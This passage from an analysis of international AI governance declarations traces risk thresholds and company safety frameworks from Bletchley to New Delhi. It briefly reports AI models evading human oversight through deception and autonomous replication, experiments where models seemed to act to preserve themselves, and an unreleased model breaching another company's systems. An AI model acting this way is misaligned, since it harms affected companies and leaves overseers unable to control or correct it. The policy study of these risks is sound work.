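By the end of 2021 governments had accepted, in non-binding texts, that AI might have unknown effects, that developers should prevent merely possible harms and that people should keep control of irreversible decisions. AI risk researchers had given little visible help. The texts' vocabulary came mostly from product safety, digital security, human rights law and environmental ethics, and reflects the concerns of those fields. The harms they describe typically fall on a consumer, a patient or a member of a minority, and come from a particular system put to a particular use. Neither text treats the most capable models as a separate class or extreme harm as a separate category.

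The OECD and UNESCO texts already covered misuse, human oversight and the need to manage risks, so finding these in a later summit declaration is weaker evidence of a new influence. Testing before release, which many people associate with the debate about frontier AI, was also in UNESCO's Recommendation two years before Bletchley. A reference to catastrophe would be stronger evidence, since UNESCO's experts included the word in May 2020 and had removed it by September.

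## The Seoul statements and company commitments of 2024

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments wrote about "catastrophic" harm from AI without defining it. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, and sixteen AI companies signed a set of commitments. The leaders' declaration contains almost no precautionary language. The ministers described specific severe risks and planned to set thresholds for them, and the companies promised to stop work on any model whose risks they could not control.

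### The leaders' declaration

The leaders came from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and supports a "risk-based approach", meaning that rules should be stricter where risks are greater. It does not mention severe, serious or catastrophic harm. The declaration therefore fails the first part of the four-part test, because it identifies no threat that would call for action before there is proof.

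The leaders "welcome" the OECD's revised Principles but only "note" the companies' commitments. In diplomatic usage, noting a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

In a Statement of Intent on AI safety science annexed to the declaration, the leaders acknowledged the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" and listed ways to build one, such as joint evaluations and incident monitoring. The statement is a plan for reducing uncertainty but gives no guidance on what to do in the meantime, so a government that preferred to wait for proof could comfortably sign it.

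### Severe risks in the Ministerial Statement

The ministers' group was larger and more varied, and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes China as having "engaged" in the discussions. Neither account gives China's reason for not joining.

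The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the Ministerial Statement in full. In paragraph 1.2, ministers accepted a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". On this reading, severity is judged as if the model had no safeguards. But the paragraph also lists existing safeguards among the criteria for assessing risk. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold because one counted the safeguards and the other did not.

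In the same paragraph, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The sentence on thresholds is wider because it also covers design and development.

The ministers didn't define "severe". They gave two examples instead, which make the word more specific than the undefined "catastrophic" of the Bletchley Declaration.

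Under paragraph 1.3, a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The wording comes from arms control. Ministers cited the treaties banning both kinds of weapon and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which is meant to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. Like the resolution, the paragraph also covers "means of delivery". AI risk researchers had raised the same danger, but diplomats already had language for it. The paragraph doesn't mention help to a state's weapons programme, and neither example covers AI-assisted cyberattacks.

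Paragraph 1.4 is much less familiar as diplomatic prose. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said it might do so through getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. This describes loss of control without using the phrase. A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Because ministers wrote "or", either one is enough for the risk to count as severe.

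The ministers were open about how little anyone knew. They wrote that risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, and they noted the importance of gathering more data about highly autonomous models. In the same sentence, they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Although the statement uses the word "preventing", acting while the data are still missing is precaution in the sense used in environmental law. The proposed action is modest and consists of working with developers on "appropriate safeguards", such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight. The duty to act is even weaker, because the safety paragraphs contain neither "shall" nor "should", and ministers mostly "recognize", "acknowledge" and "affirm".

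### The research behind paragraph 1.4

"Autonomous replication and adaptation", one of the specialist terms in paragraph 1.4, comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues. They worked at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. An AI system has this capability to the extent that it can independently make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when its current one fails. An October 2023 survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models*, already attributes the term to ARC Evals, so it was in use before the December version of the paper.

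The other phrases trace back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper argued that developers should find out both whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to. The ministers' wording follows this paper rather than *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which divided the problem in a similar way but paired dangerous capabilities with "controllability".

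| Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Use in the research of 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "autonomous replication and adaptation" | A capability; the system need not be able to escape its developer | One way of evading oversight, if done without human approval |
| "capability or propensity" | Separate things to establish about a model | Either can pose a severe risk |
| "evade human oversight" | What a misaligned system might use certain capabilities for | The heading for the whole threat |
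| "misuse or misalignment" | The two routes to extreme harm | Things to be prevented |

The change in the top row alters the meaning. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out of their definition so that it would still be useful if criminals had stolen the model and were running it themselves. In the ministers' version, replication matters because nobody has approved it. If a thief approved every copy, the model would still meet the researchers' definition but arguably not the ministers'.

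This is the strongest evidence from vocabulary in any of the texts so far. Lawyers in older fields could have supplied the harm wording of the OECD and UNESCO texts, but a diplomat would probably have found "autonomous replication and adaptation" only in the AI risk literature or in conversation with someone who had read it. Four matches in one paragraph make coincidence very unlikely, and the dates are consistent with the wording having come from that literature.

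It is less clear whose influence this was. Shevlane and colleagues came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, and from universities and non-profit institutes. One of them, Jack Clark, had represented OpenAI on the OECD's expert group before moving to Anthropic. The words could have reached ministers through independent researchers, companies, or officials who read the papers themselves.

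Shevlane and colleagues gave "extreme" a rough scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and thought sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training. The Ministerial Statement adopts the researchers' description of the threat but includes neither the scale nor a pause. Governments left pausing, the most demanding part of the response, to the companies.

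### More data and "proactive measures"

Paragraph W3, near the end of the Ministerial Statement, is the closest the summit texts come to the logic of the Rio Declaration. Ministers acknowledged the need to "gather more empirical data with regard to certain risks" and, "at the same time", the need to turn what they already knew into "empirically grounded, proactive measures" on capabilities that "could result in severe risks".

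W3 has all the parts of a precautionary rule: a grave threat, an admission that the science is incomplete, and a call for action anyway. But it does not rank the need to act above the need for more evidence. Principle 15 rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, whereas under W3 a government that delays can say it is still gathering data, as it agreed to do. A reluctant minister can also cite the phrase "empirically grounded" and question whether the evidence is strong enough yet.

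However, the Seoul Ministerial Statement is more specific about the next step than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which names no measure and no date. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and to define the capabilities that could cause it. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

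The UK government presented the Seoul ministerial statement as countries agreeing "for the first time" to develop "shared risk thresholds". That is a generous reading, because the ministers planned only to collaborate, with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration. They didn't describe the thresholds as shared, although the plan for 27 countries to develop proposals jointly suggests that they would be.

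### How a risk threshold works

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that could guide a first-year biology student through making a dangerous pathogen without safeguards that outside testers can't get round. If a new model reaches that level, the company must have those safeguards in place before release, even though nobody has used the model in an attack or can say how likely an attack is. The requirement depends on evidence of what the model can do, which the company can collect before release, whereas evidence of what people will do with it would come only afterwards, and possibly too late.

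In Randall's terms, the capability fixes the evidence required (E) and the safeguards fix the remedy (R), both of which Principle 15 leaves open.

A threshold also lets people who disagree about probabilities sign the same text. Someone who thinks no model will reach the level for decades expects to give up nothing by signing, while a person who expects it next year gets a commitment in time. The company also makes the decision before it has spent heavily on a finished model and has customers waiting for it.

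The drawback is that a threshold requires precaution only once a model crosses it. Below the threshold, the developer may continue despite any remaining doubts, so the protection depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set and who sets it. Testers may also fail to notice that a model has crossed it. Kinniment and colleagues found that 2023 systems were far from capable of autonomous replication, but warned that their results could not rule it out for the next generation.

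By 2026 it had become difficult in practice to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In effect, a company with a threshold needs a further precautionary rule for cases where it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

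### The companies' promise to stop

The UK and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but the commitments are voluntary promises by the companies that signed them. The sixteen original signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu of China.

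Each company committed to publishing a safety framework on severe risks before the French summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples. The ministers' thresholds mark where a risk becomes severe, while the companies' mark where a severe risk becomes unacceptable. Deciding what is unacceptable is a judgment about values as well as facts. Under the commitments, the companies make that judgment, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate".

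Under Paragraph IV, companies whose model reached a risk threshold would continue to develop and deploy it only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not apply mitigations to "keep risks below the thresholds".

No government had signed anything as strong as this halt clause. It comes close to reversing the burden of proof, because the developer must find that the risk is low enough before it continues. The clause covers development as well as release, and its remedy, halting the work, is drastic. But the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether the mitigations are good enough, so it accepts the burden of proof only in a limited sense.

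Companies had made this kind of promise before Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September. It matched levels of safeguards to capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks.

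Readers close to the field saw the resemblance at once. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized the text: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." The post welcomed this, but doubted that most of the signatories employed people who could do the work, and regretted that the commitments did not cover models companies use internally.

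So one small organisation, under its old name and its new one, was the source of both a term in paragraph 1.4 of the ministers' statement and the type of policy that the companies promised to write. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed themselves, so signing added little to their obligations. They may even have wanted to sign, since their rivals would be making the same promise.

Because the science was still evolving, the signatories' "approaches" to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided they explained the changes publicly. Those approaches are set out in paragraphs I to VIII, which include the halt clause in paragraph IV. Read literally, the text allows a company to drop the halt clause if it publishes its reasons.

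### Thresholds and frameworks after Seoul

The governments do not appear to have published any joint thresholds, or joint proposals for them, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Two and a half years after Seoul, OpenAI was still asking the industry to agree on common thresholds, which suggests that none were in use.

Some governments have instead required companies to set their own thresholds. METR reports that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. Thresholds have therefore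 moved from voluntary policy into law, but the companies still choose the level.

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments just before Paris, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). Around that time, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven published frameworks. Nvidia's had brought the number to twelve by March (METR, 2025), and it was still twelve that December. By then, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. A later version of METR's list still included nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

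Some published frameworks left out things the company had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Its December 2025 comparison also shows which companies had set conditions for halting.

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
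| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

Only six of the twenty signatories had written down conditions for both parts of the promise "not to develop or deploy". Meta, in one of the plainest versions, said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

The research vocabulary did not last well in these documents. Anthropic's first policy used autonomous replication and adaptation as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" for further evaluation because it no longer thought the capability, at the level first considered, called for those safeguards. In METR's 2025 summary of the dangers each policy covers, only Magic's entry names autonomous replication and adaptation, although several others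 list misalignment, loss of control or advanced autonomy.

### The halt clause in 2026

Anthropic committed in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this halt clause, but Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), released on 24 February, replaced it.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains why. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

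Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

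Neither promise applies if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The burden of evidence has also shifted. Doubt about whether the safeguards were adequate was a reason to stop under the old policy, but now the company no longer has a duty to stop if it is unsure what competitors are doing. Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not committed to pausing in these circumstances.

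Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and noted that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. That criticism is fair for the 2023 promise but harder to sustain for the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic changed its approach and published its reasons, which those commitments allowed. The new policy adds duties, including a detailed risk report every three to six months, but no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop.

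In 2026 OpenAI did almost the reverse, stopping some work while its written policy was about to change. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

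OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response in August. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and applied its strictest security to Astra before it had settled whether the model had crossed the threshold. The last step was fully precautionary. The others were partly preventive, because one of OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems. The incident involved a cyberattack and an unreleased model. Ministers in Seoul had left cyberattacks out of their examples and unreleased models out of their sentence on frameworks.

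By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, reports that the company also holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The threshold has thus led OpenAI to slow down and add protection, but not to abandon a model. It is uncertain whether the halt clause will remain in writing, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

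On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by a pause in September as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind. Anthropic had given much the same reason for no longer promising to stop unilaterally. Both companies were describing the lack of common thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready by early 2025.

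## The Paris and New Delhi declarations of 2025 and 2026

France hosted the summit after Seoul, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India co-chaired that meeting and hosted the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit under France and the AI Impact Summit under India. By the end of the New Delhi meeting, the main declarations no longer contained the wording on severe harm or the word "risk".

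### What the Paris statement kept and dropped

The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, sets six priorities, from narrowing digital divides to making AI sustainable. Safety appears in the second priority, where "safe" is one of seven adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure".

A short paragraph near the end deals with safety. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. Their one promise about risk was to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Disinformation was already a familiar problem in 2025, so under the four-part test the promise is closer to prevention than to precaution.

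The Paris declaration does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, help with chemical and biological weapons, safety testing or the government institutes that carry it out. It also drops the term "frontier AI" and the idea, which governments had endorsed at Bletchley, that developers of the most capable models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. It sets no risk thresholds and no new date for proposing them, although France was one of the 27 countries that had planned to work on them.

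The Paris signatories described an urgent need "to narrow the inequalities" and help developing countries build AI capacity, whereas those at Bletchley had called it urgent to understand the risks of frontier AI. The promises to gather knowledge also shifted away from those risks, toward observatories on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

The Paris declaration's safety paragraph had its final wording by 30 January 2025, so it was not a last-minute compromise. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reproduces a draft from that date containing the same paragraph. The paragraph is also identical in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy sent to member states on 7 February.

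### The organisers' case and the researchers' reply

France had changed the summit's focus well before the Paris statement was drafted. By July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had reported that the French hosts had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control in favour of their own vision of AI governance.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI, led the preparations for the Paris summit. She made safety one of five themes, and the agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot said, and she described the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment". Transformer reported these remarks as a dismissal of catastrophic risks in general, but her remark about evidence concerned loss of control.

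Bouverot also wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. Taken strictly, this would mean waiting wherever scientists disagree, which Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration was written to rule out. Yoshua Bengio took the opposite view before the summit, arguing that loss of control could be severe enough to justify invoking the precautionary principle. He pointed to recent experiments in which models had seemed to act to preserve themselves. People in AI policy seldom argue explicitly about precaution, but here the two sides came close to doing so.

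Banners in the main hall of the Paris summit promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The programme had no session for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. A second RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes participants hastily arranging presentations on those frameworks in hotels around the city, while the new international scientific report was discussed in a back room.

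AI risk researchers and their allies objected strongly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, thought the organisers almost seemed to be trying to undo Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In late April researchers held their own meeting in Singapore. The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) quotes Tegmark as saying that the mood there was "exactly the opposite of Paris". The researchers agreed on priorities for work against dangers such as loss of control and easily accessible bioweapons.

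Other critics welcomed the change in language. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green approved of the move away from rhetoric about existential threats, though they too thought governments had missed an opportunity. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argued that "AI safety" had always suggested keeping AI from escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. It said policymakers had stretched the phrase to discuss real problems such as cybersecurity while placating people who feared extinction.

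The statement contains very little about present harms apart from information integrity. It deals with jobs and energy mainly through promises to study them, and the word "harm" does not occur. This suggests that the organisers were not only trying to replace speculative harms with present ones.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford lists four other Bletchley signatories that did not sign in Paris: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines.

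The Law Gazette reported that the US gave no formal reasons. The vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The safety paragraph contains no regulation, so this warning is very unlikely to have been an objection to it. The emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability seems a likelier explanation, and Transformer had predicted that it would put the Trump administration off.

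A British government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the US lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with.

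The complaint about national security has some basis, because a footnote in the Council of the EU's copy limits the statement to civil uses of AI. But it also describes this as the approach of previous summits, and Britain had hosted one of the two and co-hosted the other.

### "Potential security aspects" in New Delhi

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". One sentence in it resembles a sentence in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) closely enough to compare the two part by part.

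| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "we affirm that" | "Noting that" |
| What to do | "deepening our understanding" | "deepening our understanding" |
| Of what | "these potential risks" and "actions to address them" | "the potential security aspects" |
| How pressing | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |
| Reason given | AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" | None |

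Someone in New Delhi may have worked from the Bletchley text, although "deepening our understanding" is common enough in diplomatic prose for the match to be a coincidence. The rest of the New Delhi wording is weaker. It refers to "aspects", which could be good or bad, instead of risks, and it no longer mentions actions. "Remains important" suggests that nothing has changed lately, whereas the drafters at Bletchley gave the speed of change as their reason for urgency. The New Delhi wording is also grammatically weaker because it appears in a clause that only introduces the main one.

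In that main clause, the participants "recognize the importance" of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may use if they wish. The passage identifies no threat, so the other three parts of the four-part test have nothing to apply to. The Bletchley sentence was modest, in that governments described understanding rather than action as urgent, but they did state what they were worried about.

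Press accounts made the New Delhi declaration sound more cautious than it is. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an agency report, described a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these three risks.

### Four words across five texts

The counts of four words below show how far the vocabulary changed. They cover the body of each text, excluding headings, annexes and lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "harmful", which occurs twice in the Bletchley Declaration.

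| Text | Countries | "Risk" | "Harm" | "Safety" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 22 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Paris and New Delhi declarations are each more than half as long as Bletchley's, so their shorter length explains little of the fall. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris declaration refer to the earlier summits.

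Word counts like these show what a text is about better than they show how precautionary it is. The Seoul ministers never used "harm" or "catastrophic", yet they described severe risk more specifically than any of the other four texts. One of their 20 uses of "safety" is in "social safety nets". Zero counts are easier to interpret, because a text can't discuss danger without "risk", "harm" or "safety" unless it uses some other word, and the only candidate in the New Delhi declaration is "security". The word "voluntary", which appears ten times, may be a better guide to the drafters' concerns.

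### A paragraph settled nine days early

The security paragraph was finished before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted working document dated 10 February, contains the exact text that participants adopted on 19 February. A second Council note, dated 13 February, sent delegations the same paragraph so that the European Commission could endorse the declaration. The only changes to the declaration after 10 February were to the list of endorsers and small corrections of language.

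The cover page of 10 February calls the attached text "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. None appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether India first proposed stronger wording on risk and other governments removed it. One clue to what they did negotiate is Bertuzzi's report (2026), *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, that the EU had been uneasy about commitments implied in the draft and about new bodies that would duplicate the work of the United Nations. The EU apparently thought the text committed governments to too much. A drafter answering that complaint would be likely to add phrases such as "take note of" and "voluntary and non-binding", though they may have been there from the start.

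### The endorsers and the company commitments

India's government delayed the declaration by a day, to 21 February, to collect more signatures. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. Of the countries represented at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

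The United States endorsed the declaration the day after Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI". The two positions are compatible if the declaration imposes no rules. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

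Companies made two promises of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). They agreed to produce evidence on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, and to help build tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures.

Both are useful, but neither concerns severe risk. The Seoul commitments also relied on testing, but those tests were meant to determine whether a model was too dangerous to release. The New Delhi tests are meant to determine whether a model works properly for users such as a Tamil-speaking farmer. A bad result gives a company a reason to improve the model, but the company has no duty to withhold it.

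*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were absent from the official outcome. Stuart Russell was more positive, calling it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoping they would lead to binding agreements.

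### The United Kingdom's change of policy

The British government did more than any other to put severe risk on the summits' agenda, but its language changed after 2024. After refusing to sign the Paris declaration, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa explains in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that security means protecting systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people, while safety also covers unintended failures and harm to society. The institute also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. Britain and the United States proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes as well, but the other members refused.

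In an official letter of July 2025, the minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the reasons for not signing in Paris almost word for word. In keeping with the new vocabulary, she wrote of "AI security" twice and did not use the word "safety". She also promised AI legislation, but Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the bill as delayed indefinitely.

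Many commentators attribute the change to wanting to please the Trump administration and avoid tariffs. The Queen Mary analysis doubts this "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks instead for domestic causes, such as the government's view of AI as an engine of growth. Britain had turned down the Paris statement for being vague about governance and national security. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer about both, and this time the United States had endorsed the text too. That doesn't prove that Britain followed the United States, but its stated reasons for turning down the Paris statement cannot be the only ones.

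Britain also continued to work on risk. It kept co-leading joint testing with other institutes and released a new edition of the international scientific report before the New Delhi summit.

### Three explanations for the weaker wording

The sequence of events does not fit well with the idea that the hosts gave up strong wording to gain more members. The number of countries did triple between Bletchley and New Delhi while the references to risk fell to none, and a text that both Iran and Israel can endorse is unlikely to be demanding. But the risk wording was dropped in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the weaker text. Many countries can also agree on firm language, as the UNESCO Recommendation shows, though governments spent months negotiating it.

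The trade-off is more plausible for the change from the Paris declaration to the New Delhi one. The New Delhi text dropped "safety" as well as the references to gender equality, sustainable development and the UN's plans for AI governance, most of which the Trump administration would have disliked.

The dates better support a deliberate turn towards growth and access. France had moved away from frontier risk by July 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election and long before the January draft. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment. India's minister for electronics said more than $200 billion was expected over two years. Singh (2026), writing for Carnegie India, argues that the summit also established development as a legitimate aim for AI cooperation, rather than something to take up after the safety questions. For a country whose people can't yet use AI in their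 own language, exclusion is already a harm, and a rule that slows everyone down could make it worse.

That argument explains why the declarations added other subjects, but not why they had to drop risk. The Bletchley declaration had covered both, and India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the New Delhi summit that countries must "find collective solutions for mitigating risks".

The third explanation is that the work moved to other bodies and no longer needed a place in summit declarations. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The UN has since appointed the panel's 40 members, and Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports from the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings points to the safety institutes and the OECD's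 system for company reporting, and concludes that safety persists in the practical work of testing and standards. This explanation fits research and testing, but it fits the joint thresholds less well, because no other international body seems to have taken them over.

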